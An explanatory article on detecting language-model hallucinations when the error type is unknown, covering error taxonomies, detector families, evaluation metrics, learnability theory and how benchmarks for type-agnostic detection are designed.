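# Detecting AI hallucinations without knowing the type of error

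## What hallucination detectors look at and what they must decide

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes a question, document or instruction and produces the words likely to come next. Its output is usually fluent whether or not it is right. A hallucination is output that is false, or that lacks support in the evidence or instructions the model should have followed. A hallucination detector is a separate procedure that tries to find such output. Some detectors return only a verdict, but most return a number that should be higher for hallucinated text than for sound text.

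The term "hallucination" is older than chatbots. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summarization then used it for statements that the source document does not support, and later work extended it to falsehoods in general. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations also comes from summarization research and is still in use. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates it with a news article on the approval of the first Ebola vaccine in the United States. A summary stating that the regulator rejected the vaccine is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the article. A summary adding that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is extrinsic, because the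 article neither confirms nor refutes it.

### Four types of error

Published taxonomies differ in their names and their number of categories, but four types cover most of what detectors have to find.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Invented example | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | A statement conflicts with established knowledge of the world | Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, the model answers "1947" (the year was 1937) | Knowledge of the world |
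| Faithfulness | A statement contradicts the text supplied to the model, or finds no support in it | A visitor leaflet has the walkway closing at 9 p.m.; the model's summary has it open all night | The supplied text |
| Reasoning | A step does not follow from the steps before it, or conflicts with them | "The bridge opened in 1937, so its fiftieth anniversary fell in 1997" | The response itself |
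| Instruction | The response ignores an explicit requirement | Asked for two sentences, the model writes six | The user's prompt |

The last column matters most for detection. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own, similar list of types, noting that each calls for different evidence and that one response can contain several.

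Papers disagree on whether instruction errors count as hallucinations and how to classify them. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), whose taxonomy is widely copied, puts them under faithfulness, together with broken logic and contradictions of the supplied text. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) gives them their own category. Liu, Gangal and colleagues leave them out, arguing that a model can have a correct picture of the world and still ignore the goal. This is a fair reason not to call them hallucinations, since an answer of the wrong length may contain nothing false. The label matters less to someone monitoring a model, who will want to know about the failure whatever it is called.

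The types also overlap. If the leaflet correctly prints 1937 and the summary gives 1947, the summary contains both a factual error and a faithfulness error. A sentence can also contain only one of the two. Suppose the leaflet never mentions the colour of the bridge, and the summary correctly calls it orange. The sentence is true but unsupported by the leaflet, which *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) calls a "factual hallucination". *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a sharper example, in which the supplied passage states that water has a smell, so the sentence "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful. Conversely, if the leaflet misprints a date, a summary that repeats it is faithful but false.

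Whether a sentence is a hallucination depends on what it is compared with. Liu, Gangal and colleagues define hallucination formally. For an output y with a set of claims C(y), a truth function T labels each claim true, false or unknown, based on a reference world W (a document, a database or the real world) and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. The output y contains a hallucination if and only if T labels at least one claim false. In their example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This answer is a hallucination if the reference is the passage, but correct if the reference is the real world.

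This definition still leaves room for disagreement about the orange bridge. If the leaflet is the only reference, the claim about the bridge's colour would ordinarily be classed as unknown, and the definition does not count unknown claims as hallucinations. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does count unsupported additions as errors, but only in tasks that require strict adherence to the supplied text, which include summaries but not short stories.

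### How the text comes about, and what a detector can read

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. After "The bridge opened in", a model might put 0.55 on "1937", 0.20 on "1933" and scatter the rest. For a prompt x and a response of L tokens, the probability of the whole response is the product of the steps:

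P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, x)

Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, stress that a language model produces a new set of probabilities at every token, whereas an ordinary classifier produces one set over a fixed list of labels. The language model's uncertainty therefore can't be read from a single set.

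Each chosen token also becomes input for the next step. If a model writes "1947" when that year is wrong, and continues "so its fiftieth anniversary fell in 1997", the arithmetic is still valid. The same continuation would be a reasoning error after "1937".

To get from input to probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for that token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The hidden state contains information about the text so far, some of which never appears in the words.

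What a detector can read therefore depends on who runs it. Kang and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- Black-box access gives only the text. An outside user can also ask the same question several times and compare the answers.
- Gray-box access adds some internal signals, most often the token probabilities.
- White-box access opens up everything, including hidden states and attention weights (numbers that govern how strongly each token draws on earlier ones). In practice this means running the model oneself.

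Some detectors partly get around a closed model by feeding its finished text through a second, open model and reading that model's hidden states. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, describe these detectors and ask researchers to report that the signal comes from a model that did not write the text.

### Four families of detector

Training-free scores are computed from a model's probabilities, samples or internal states without any training on labelled hallucinations. One is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, with a low average taken as a warning sign. Another measures how much several sampled answers to the same question disagree, on the theory that invented content changes from one sample to the next.

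Probes are small classifiers that learn from hidden states. A developer collects outputs labeled hallucinated or sound and trains the probe to tell them apart. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear probe, which gives token i the score p_i = σ(w·h_i + b). Here h_i is the hidden state, the weights w and the constant b are learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

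Judges are language models prompted to decide whether a text contains a hallucination. The prompt can cover one type of error ("does this contradict the leaflet?") or any error. A judge doesn't need access to the internals of the model that wrote the text, but it can hallucinate too.

Evidence checkers compare the text with an outside source, such as the supplied document, an encyclopedia or search results. Many first split a response into single claims, fetch evidence for each, and then decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches, which makes such pipelines too slow to run while a model writes.

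These categories overlap. For example, a judge with the leaflet in its prompt does the same job as a checker. Even a "training-free" detector usually needs labeled examples, because somebody has to decide how high a score must be to count as an alarm.

### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

That cut-off is the threshold. Suppose a detector scores ten responses, four of them hallucinated:

| | Scores |
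|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Correct | 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.45, the detector flags five responses, three hallucinated and two correct. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated, 3 of 5, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of correct responses that the detector flags, 2 of 6, or 33%.

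F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.67 here. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of correct outputs that the detector doesn't flag, which is 71% here.

All of these measures change with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75 there are no false alarms, but recall falls from 75% to 50%. At 0.28 the detector catches every hallucination but also flags half the correct responses. Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are. If the same four hallucinations were among 600 correct responses and the false positive rate stayed at 33%, the detector would catch three hallucinations and raise 200 false alarms, so its precision would drop to about 1.5%.

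AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct output, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten responses give 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one hallucination and one correct output. The hallucination scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Kang and colleagues report that researchers generally prefer threshold-free measures because different methods score on different scales. Anyone who deploys the detector still has to pick a threshold.

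A pooled AUROC can also hide a detector's failure on one type of error. Suppose the hallucination that scored 0.30 was a reasoning error and the other three were factual. The detector ranks 17 of 18 pairs correctly on the factual errors, an AUROC of 0.94, but only 3 of 6 on the reasoning error, which is no better than guessing. Across all 24 pairs, the AUROC is still 0.83.

A detector can score a whole response, a sentence, a claim or a token. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the task as giving every token a score between 0 and 1. Precision and recall are then the same fractions as before, counted over tokens.

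### Two separate difficulties

A detector may not know which type of error to look for, and it may have to decide before the text is finished. These two handicaps are easy to confuse because a program that monitors a model's output as it is written often has both. Either can occur without the other, so there are four possible situations, illustrated here with one imagined detector each.

| | Decision after the text is complete (post-hoc) | Decision while the model writes (on-the-fly) |
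|---|---|---|
| Type known | A checker sets the finished summary beside the leaflet and flags sentences that the leaflet does not support | A probe trained on wrong dates scores each date as the model produces it |
| Type unknown | A judge reads the prompt, the leaflet and the whole response, and answers whether anything in it is a hallucination | A monitor computes one score at every token and stops the model above a fixed threshold, whatever the error turns out to be |

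The top row shows type-specific detection, in which a developer builds, trains or tunes a method for one error type and tests it on that type. Knowing the type lets the developer choose suitable evidence, training examples and a threshold. The bottom row shows type-agnostic detection, in which one method with one threshold must handle every error type.

A probe can be tested on errors of unknown type in two ways. In the first, the probe has been trained on a mixture of all four types but receives no label saying which one is present. In the second, the type is absent from the data used to train and tune the probe. The second test is stricter, so a probe that does well on the first may still do poorly on the second.

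The columns differ in how much text the detector has. A post-hoc detector can use the end of a response to judge its beginning, while an on-the-fly detector has only the prompt and the tokens generated so far. A detector's column depends on when the decision is made, not on the detector's family, since a judge can read a half-written response after each sentence and a probe can score a finished one. If a probe scores every token as it appears, but the scores are averaged over the complete response before anyone acts on them, it belongs in the left-hand column however fast it runs.

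## Why the error type is unknown during generation, and why that makes detection harder

Anyone who monitors a chatbot's output rarely knows in advance which type of error is coming.

### What settles the type, and when

Both whether an error exists and what type it is depend on more than the generated text. Belikova and Rykov treat hallucination as a property of the whole configuration of input, output, available evidence and unit under evaluation, such as a sentence or a claim.

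While the model is writing, part of that configuration is still missing. Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence summary of the bridge leaflet, and the model has so far written "The bridge opened in 1947". The date looks wrong, but the sentence may continue "or so many visitors believe; the leaflet gives 1937", in which case there is no error. If the model later adds a third sentence, the response will contain an instruction error that no one could have detected from the words of the first two.

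The error type is still unknown when the text is finished. To label an error as factual or unfaithful, somebody has to compare the text with the facts or the source, and that comparison would already reveal the error. The prompt can only suggest which types are more likely. A request with no document attached leaves little source material to contradict, and a maths problem makes reasoning errors likely.

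One answer can also contain several types of error. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, write that hallucinations are "rarely pure but often mixtures". Their example is a medical answer that misidentifies a disease and then builds a distorted diagnosis on that mistake. A detector that looks only for false facts might catch the misidentification but miss the faulty reasoning that follows.

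No fixed list of error types covers everything. The test sets that Belikova and Rykov compare use categories such as "stating opinion as fact", "nuanced meaning shift", "overreliance" and "irrelevant", and a category in one set can correspond to several in another, and vice versa. Adding an "other" category makes any list technically complete, but a developer can't collect representative examples of "other" or decide what evidence would expose it.

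Given the same errors and the same signals, type-agnostic detection can't be easier than type-specific detection. Anyone who knows the type can ignore it, so the best possible result with the type is at least as good as the best without it. We can't tell from this argument how large the gap is, and it could be zero. If some internal signal accompanied every kind of error and nothing else, knowing the type would add nothing. Most of the disagreement about general detectors is over whether such a signal exists, which is an empirical question.

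### Two calculations

Without a signal shared by all error types, a developer can run several type-specific detectors side by side and flag an output whenever any of them fires. Suppose three detectors, for factual, faithfulness and reasoning errors, each wrongly flag 5% of correct outputs, and their mistakes are independent. A correct output passes all three with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, so together they flag 14.3% of correct outputs. That is 143 false alarms per 1,000 correct outputs, compared with 50 for a single detector.

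To bring the combined false positive rate back to 5%, each of the three detectors needs a false positive rate a such that 1 − (1 − a)³ = 0.05, which gives a ≈ 1.7%. With these stricter thresholds, each detector will usually miss more of the errors it was built to find. If the three detectors stayed at 5% instead, adding a fourth for instruction errors, also at 5%, would raise the combined rate to 18.5%.

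The total depends on whether the three detectors flag correct outputs independently. It would be 5% if they always flagged the same ones and 15% if no two ever flagged the same one.

Using one detector for everything avoids this build-up of false alarms but creates a different problem. Suppose a detector catches 90% of factual errors, 50% of faithfulness errors and 10% of reasoning errors. Its overall recall depends on how common each type is:

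| | Factual | Faithfulness | Reasoning | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on each type | 90% | 50% | 10% | |
| Mix of errors in the test | 60% | 30% | 10% | 54 + 15 + 1 = 70% |
| Mix of errors in use | 10% | 30% | 60% | 9 + 15 + 6 = 30% |

Both rows use the same detector, so the 70% a developer reports depends as much on the test's mix of errors as on the detector.

In real data, the mix of error types varies by task. Zeng and colleagues sorted errors by source into factual and reasoning failures. Reasoning failures made up 88.9% of 3,499 errors on Natural, an instruction-following benchmark, and 98.1% of 1,985 errors on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. A detector that caught 90% of factual errors and 10% of reasoning errors would catch about 19% of all errors on Natural and 12% on MATH-500. The study had no category for ignored instructions, even though Natural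 tests instruction-following, so a longer list of types might well have produced different shares.

### Errors outside the known classes

Telling factual errors from reasoning errors, given examples of both, is ordinary classification, because every test item belongs to a class seen in training. In open-set recognition, an item may belong to none of those classes, and the classifier must be able to report that. Out-of-distribution detection is a closely related task, which Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, describe as identifying test samples whose class did not occur in training. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a giraffe as one or the other, and they liken this mistake to a hallucination.

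A detector may miss a type of error it wasn't trained on. A probe trained on wrong dates and unsupported summaries has no category for a response that runs to six sentences when the user asked for two. It will still give the response an error score, and that score may well be low.

The comparison with out-of-distribution detection fails because an out-of-distribution detector only has to find unfamiliar inputs, while a hallucination detector has to find false statements. If a model writes "1947" instead of "1937", the text still looks familiar, so a detector that flags unfamiliar text would miss the error. The same detector could wrongly flag a correct answer about an obscure bridge, because that answer may resemble nothing in the training data.

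*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) points out that researchers can build an out-of-distribution test from two datasets, treating one as familiar and the other as foreign. Hallucinations don't come already separated like this, because the same prompt can yield a correct answer on one attempt and a false one on the next. Li and colleagues therefore sample 20 answers to each question and compare each with a reference answer by word overlap. They count the prompt as sound only if at least 18 answers pass this comparison.

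Liu, Pourreza and colleagues add three practical obstacles. Many out-of-distribution methods need statistics about the training data, but a language model's training data is enormous and often secret. A conventional classifier has at most thousands of classes, while a language model chooses among hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model may also choose tokens randomly.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues adapt two methods. One measures how far the model's final hidden state lies from the boundary at which a different token would become the top choice, and averages this distance over the finished response. On a set of commonsense questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.63 for a score based on token probabilities. The method treats the language model itself as the classifier, with tokens as its classes, so the score reflects how close the model came to choosing other tokens. The result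 doesn't show whether a trained detector can handle an error type missing from its training data.

Even a perfect analogy with out-of-distribution detection would provide no general guarantee. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), a theoretical study of false detail in reconstructed images and signals, notes that out-of-distribution detection has guarantees only for particular architectures, inputs or classes of problem.

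### A theory of when detection is possible

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines what a detector could learn with unlimited time and computing power. It builds on a branch of learning theory that defines a "language" as a set of strings. In the paper, each language represents a possible world and contains the statements that are true in that world.

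Detection can be modelled as a game between an adversary and a detector, played over a countable list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂ and so on. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, as the set of true statements, and also picks the set G of statements that the language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The adversary then reveals the true statements one at a time, in any order, as long as each appears eventually. After each one, the detector may check whether particular statements belong to G, and must then answer whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its answers are correct from some finite point onwards, even if nobody can tell when that point has come.

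Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with whole numbers. Let Lᵢ be the multiples of i, and let K be the even numbers. A model that produces multiples of 4 is sound, while one that produces multiples of 3 hallucinates, because some of those are odd. A detector can succeed on this collection, although they mistakenly say that none can. The greatest common divisor of the numbers revealed so far must eventually settle at 2, which identifies K, and the detector can then search the model's output, G, for odd numbers.

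The slip doesn't affect their main theorem, which states that detection in the limit is possible for a collection if and only if identification is, meaning that a learner could work out K from the same examples. The proof runs in both directions:

- Given a method for identifying K, the detector takes the current guess at K and checks a growing list of statements. If the model can produce one that the guess excludes, the detector reports a hallucination.
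- Given a detector, a learner can identify K by treating each candidate language as if it were a language model. The revealed examples eliminate any candidate that lacks a true statement. The detector eliminates any candidate that contains all of K and something more. The first candidate on the list to survive both checks is eventually K.

In 1980, the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out which collections of languages allow identification. Every language L in the collection must have a finite "tell-tale", a set of its members such that no language in the collection contains the tell-tale and is a proper subset of L. For the multiples of i, the tell-tale can be just the number i.

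Many collections have no such tell-tales. In one example, the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The model can produce every statement. The adversary shows statement 1 repeatedly until the detector answers "hallucinates", which it must eventually do because statement 1 might be the only true one. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats it until the detector gives that answer again, and so on without end. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model does not hallucinate, yet the detector has answered "hallucinates" infinitely often.

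Identification from true examples is hard because they never rule out a candidate that is too broad. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that identification fails even for the collection of all regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many internal states can recognise.

In a second version of the game, the adversary must go through every possible statement and correctly label it true or false. Detection then becomes possible for every countable collection, because the detector only has to report a hallucination once it finds that the model can produce a statement labelled false. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training detectors on expert-labelled errors.

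The proof's detector never generalises. It relies on eventually receiving the exact false statement with its label. The theorem therefore doesn't cover unseen error types, such as when a probe trained on wrong dates is applied to a faulty inference for which it has no label.

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications make the impossibility result stronger, since a task that is impossible with unlimited computing and clean data should remain impossible without them. That seems right for computing power and data quality. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) lists decades of work on learning from examples that contain errors or gaps. But other assumptions change the task itself. The game has no prompts, so it doesn't naturally cover unfaithful summaries or ignored instructions, although Karbasi and colleagues expect their results to extend to prompts.

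The verdict also applies to the whole model, which fails if G contains even one false statement. Every chatbot in use would fail that test. By contrast, detection in the limit is trivial for one fixed statement, even from true examples alone, because a detector can call the statement false until it appears among the examples. This rule is eventually right about any given statement, but it is useless in practice because it flags every true statement that hasn't appeared yet.

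Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could decide if the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold, which would be closer to what users need. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies error rates in generation rather than detection. It proves that for any error rate above zero, there are collections that an algorithm can generate from at that rate but not at a lower one. Neither paper estimates how many labelled errors a working detector needs, or which types of error those should be.

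### The case for narrow detectors

Some researchers would instead respond to this difficulty by giving up on general detectors, at least for now. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) summarise their experiments in the title of their paper, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They recommend working on "specific, clearly defined sub-hallucinations", for example by checking whether the model knows the person or thing it is writing about, or by finding the mechanism by which it switches between the supplied text and its own memory.

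They take this advice from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, typically images, with small changes that make a classifier go wrong. Defences in that field mostly target one kind of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain why combining these defences is hard. In a simple statistical model, a classifier can rely on one strong feature, which survives slight noise spread over the whole input but not a large change in one place. It can also rely on many weak features, which survive the large change but not the spread-out noise. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier in this model does better than chance on average across the two kinds of attack. On real images, training against several kinds at once usually raised error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against each alone.

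Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) later found, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, that existing defences gave little protection against attacks that were missing from training. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which covers 32 attacks of five types, reports that robustness to one type can even reduce robustness to another.

Detectors aimed at narrow targets have had some success. *HACK* (2025) concerns a single error, in which the model has the relevant knowledge but answers wrongly. Linear probes trained under one style of prompt came within 5% of their usual performance under other styles. Obeso and colleagues likewise restrict their real-time probes to invented names, dates and other entities. In *Position*, an essay on attacks against language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that well-defined sub-problems, unlike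 vague ones, let researchers measure progress and build on each other's work.

This is good advice for research, but I would not extend it to monitoring without qualification.

A monitor has to handle any type of error, and the adversarial results count against narrow tools because they show that a defence against one type of attack gives little protection against others. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a hallucinating model, unlike an attacker, isn't looking for the weakest point in a defence. A monitor's performance on the usual mix of errors therefore matters more than its worst case.

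Narrow detectors also need a router to choose between them. Suppose each detector catches 90% of its own error type and 10% of all others, and the router picks the right detector for 70% of errors. The system then catches 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% of errors, fewer than a single general detector with 70% recall. The router must also select a detector before anyone knows whether there is an error.

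Running every detector at once avoids having to guess the error type, but it brings back the false alarms. Li and colleagues show how to control them. For each score, they calculate the share of known sound prompts that score at least as high as the new prompt. With four scores and a 10% limit on false alarms, their rule (leaving out a small correction) flags the prompt if at least one of these conditions holds: the smallest share is at most 1.2%, the second smallest at most 2.4%, the third at most 3.6%, or the largest at most 4.8%. In their experiments, they tuned the constant behind these limits to reach the 10% rate.

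With Llama-3.1-8B, the combination caught 88% of hallucination-prone prompts on the TriviaQA dataset, while the single scores caught between 57% and 87%. On CoQA, a dataset of questions about a passage, the combination caught 65% and the single scores between 51% and 68%. Word overlap between sampled answers was the best single score on CoQA but the worst on TriviaQA, so a developer who chose a score based on one dataset could get poor results on another.

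Both datasets contain short question answering, so the experiment doesn't test unseen error types. It doesn't test early decisions either, because the method needs many complete answers to each question. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't be applied to a problem until someone has designed a score for it.

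## How detection is tested without type labels

A good test of type-agnostic detection requires more than withholding the error type from the detector. The result also depends on which errors the researcher includes in the training and test data and how they combine the results. Five test designs are common, ordered here roughly from the easiest to the hardest to carry out well.

| Design | Errors in the training data | Errors in the test |
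|---|---|---|
| Pooled test | All four types, labelled only "hallucinated" | All four types, one overall score |
| Breakdown by type | All four types, labelled only "hallucinated" | All four types, one result for each |
| One type to the rest | For example, factual errors only | Faithfulness, reasoning and instruction errors |
| Leave one type out | For example, everything except instruction errors | Instruction errors |
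| Unsorted mixture | Whatever the developer has | Outputs from real use, of unknown type |

Every design includes correct outputs in both the training and test data. For a training-free score, the middle column shows the errors a developer uses to tune the score's settings and threshold.

### All types under one label

A detector that scores well on a pooled test ranks errors above correct outputs on that mixture without type labels, but it may still fail on some types or do worse on a different mixture.

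The pooled score can also be misleading when a detector's scores run higher on one task than on another. Suppose a detector gives these scores to eight outputs:

| Task | Correct | Hallucinated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Maths problems | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.75 |

The detector makes no mistakes within each task. Pooling the tasks creates 16 pairs of one hallucination and one correct output. The detector is wrong on the four that compare a bad summary with a correct maths solution, so the pooled AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75.

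The pooled AUROC of 0.75 is fair to the detector if it has to use a single threshold for both tasks. At 0.25 it catches all four errors but also flags both correct maths solutions, and at 0.65 it raises no false alarms but misses both bad summaries. However, the prompt usually shows whether the task is a maths problem, so each task can have its own threshold. With 0.25 for summaries and 0.65 for maths, the detector would make no mistakes. Researchers should therefore report the AUROC within each task as well as the pooled one.

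Pooling can also make a useless detector look good. For example, a test set might contain 100 summaries, 90 of them hallucinated, and 100 maths solutions, 10 of them hallucinated. A detector that gives every summary 0.8 and every maths solution 0.2 has an AUROC of 0.5 within each task, because all its scores are tied. When the tasks are pooled, its AUROC is 0.90, because most hallucinations are summaries and most correct outputs are maths solutions. Dubanowska and colleagues found this effect on RAGTruth, a widely used collection of responses in which human annotators marked the errors.

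### Results for each type

Breaking results down by type shows weaknesses that the overall figure doesn't. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, had a language model write nine kinds of wrong answers to questions about company filings, then tested a judge on them. The judge's overall accuracy was 80.2%, but the share of hallucinations it missed ranged from 5.3% to 46.8%, depending on the kind.

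Even with a list of error types, it takes work to get examples of each. When Chen, Zhu and Wang asked a model for a particular type of error, it produced that type between 66.3% and 100% of the time, depending on the type, so they needed a separate check before they could trust the labels. They also built a two-stage judge that reached 95.6% accuracy, but its instructions include the correct answer. No monitor has that answer, so the figure doesn't show how accurate detection would be in use.

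Recall is easy to report by type because every missed hallucination belongs to some type. Precision usually isn't, because false alarms are correct outputs and have no error type. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 factual errors and 8 of 10 reasoning errors, and raises 40 false alarms. Counting all 40 against each type gives a precision of 80/120, or 67%, for factual errors and 8/48, or 17%, for reasoning errors. The detector catches 80% of each type, so the gap only reflects how many errors of each type the test contained. Dividing the 40 false alarms between the types would be arbitrary, because none of them belongs to either type.

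Precision can be broken down by predicted type if the detector also names the type it suspects, because each false alarm then has a predicted type. It can also be broken down by task, because each task has its own correct outputs. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) reports precision by task for RAGTruth. A fine-tuned language model that marked hallucinated tokens had a precision of 63% on question answering, 55% on descriptions of structured data and 52% on news summaries. These figures don't cleanly compare skill across tasks, because precision rises with the share of errors, and between 18% and 64% of the test responses contained a hallucination, depending on the task.

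Researchers can also calculate AUROC for each type of error by comparing errors of that type with correct outputs. The correct outputs should come from the same tasks as the errors. If a researcher compares reasoning errors in maths solutions with correct summaries, a detector can get a perfect score just by recognising maths.

Good results on each of the four types would rule out an unnoticed failure on one of them. But the detector was trained on examples of all four, so the results are no evidence of how well it would detect a fifth.

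### Types missing from training

Cross-type transfer is a more direct test. A researcher trains a probe on one type of error, such as factual errors, and tests it on every type, then repeats this with each of the other types as the training set. Four types give 16 combinations. In four of these, the training and test types match, which is ordinary type-specific detection. The other 12 measure transfer.

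If a probe trained on wrong dates also finds faulty inferences, the two kinds of error must share something the probe can detect. This might be a general sign of error in the hidden states, or just that both kinds of hallucinated output are longer than correct ones. If the probe misses faulty inferences, a general signal may still exist, because the probe may have learned a feature specific to dates instead.

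Leaving one type out resolves part of this ambiguity. The researcher trains the probe on three types, which makes a feature peculiar to one of them less useful, and then tests it on the fourth. This is also closer to how a monitor would be used, since a developer would normally train it on every known type and worry about unknown ones.

The left-out error type has to be absent from all data used to train the detector or to choose a layer, a setting or a threshold. This is harder when a response contains several errors. If instruction errors are left out, a summary that ignores the length limit can't go into the training data, even if it also contains a wrong date.

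The choice of correct outputs in the training data can also distort the test. Suppose a researcher leaves out reasoning errors, all of which come from maths problems. If the training data contain no maths, the test changes both the task and the error type. If they contain only correct maths solutions, the probe can learn to label all maths as correct, and will then miss the reasoning errors it is tested on. Researchers can avoid both problems by using tasks that each contain several types of error, so that removing one type still leaves correct and hallucinated outputs for each task.

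Whether an error type counts as unseen also depends on how finely researchers divide the types. Leaving out all reasoning errors is a much harder test than leaving out "wrong dates" while keeping "wrong numbers". Even with broad categories, four types give only four results, one for each type left out. Success in all four would be encouraging, but that is a small sample for predicting performance on errors that nobody has categorised.

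### A new dataset is not a new error type

Many experiments change the dataset and treat the result as evidence about error types. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026), one of several works that test across datasets, trains on one dataset, tests on the other five, and calls this "leave-one-out". Datasets differ in topic, answer length, prompt format, share of errors and labelling method, so a drop in performance could come from any of these.

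To separate them, a researcher has to change one thing at a time. Here are invented results for a probe trained on wrong dates in summaries of bridge leaflets:

| Test errors | Source material | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates | Bridge leaflets | 0.90 |
| Faulty calculations | Bridge leaflets | 0.85 |
| Wrong dates | Museum guides | 0.72 |
| Faulty calculations | Museum guides | 0.68 |

In the middle rows, changing the error type lowers the score by 0.05, while changing the source material lowers it by 0.18. This suggests that most of the fall from 0.90 to 0.68 between the first and last tests comes from the change in source material. Someone who ran only those two tests might attribute the whole fall to the new type of error.

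Two datasets with different names may both consist mostly of wrong facts. If a probe trained on one also works on the other, it has generalized to new topics and formats, but the result doesn't test whether it can detect a new type of error.

### Mixtures that nobody sorted

In the last design, researchers collect outputs from real use, so they don't control which types of hallucination appear. People then label each output as hallucinated or correct, and may also label the type. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), for example, treats detecting a hallucination and categorizing it as separate tasks.

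A good score on an unsorted mixture of hallucinations is the best available evidence that a detector will work in the setting the outputs came from, but it is weak evidence that the detector catches rare errors. If 10 of 500 hallucinations are ignored instructions, a detector that misses all 10 loses only two percentage points of recall. A good score also doesn't show that the detector can catch types of error it wasn't trained on, because the developer may have trained it on the same types without knowing it.

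### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together

A benchmark is a standard set of test cases with rules for scoring. Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector has no score of its own, only a score on a particular benchmark. They describe a benchmark B by six parts:

- D, the distribution of test cases, each with an input x, an output y, the available evidence E and a label ℓ
- p, the provenance of the errors
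- g, the granularity, meaning the unit of text that gets a label
- 𝓛, the set of possible labels
- λ, the rule by which annotators assign them
- μ, the measure that compares the detector's verdict with the label

The score of detector d is then

S(d; B) = average of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ) over test cases from D

The function Π converts the detector's output into the form that the benchmark requires, and the choice of conversion can decide the result. Suppose a detector scores one token of a six-token sentence 0.9 and the other five 0.1, and the benchmark needs one verdict for the whole sentence. With a threshold of 0.5, the sentence is flagged if Π takes the highest score, 0.9, but passes if Π takes the average, 0.23.

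As written, the formula applies to accuracy, which is an average over single outputs. AUROC and F1 need a slightly different formula, but they depend on the same six parts.

Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks along three axes, one of which is provenance, or how the errors came about. In natural benchmarks such as RAGTruth, a model made the errors while doing its normal task. In semi-natural ones, a model made the errors under conditions arranged to provoke them. PsiloQA, for example, withholds the text needed to answer the question. In synthetic ones such as HaluEval, someone inserts the errors or instructs a model to write them. Synthetic errors make it easy to put several types into the same source material, which a clean test of transfer needs, but a detector may then learn traces of the insertion instead of signs of error.

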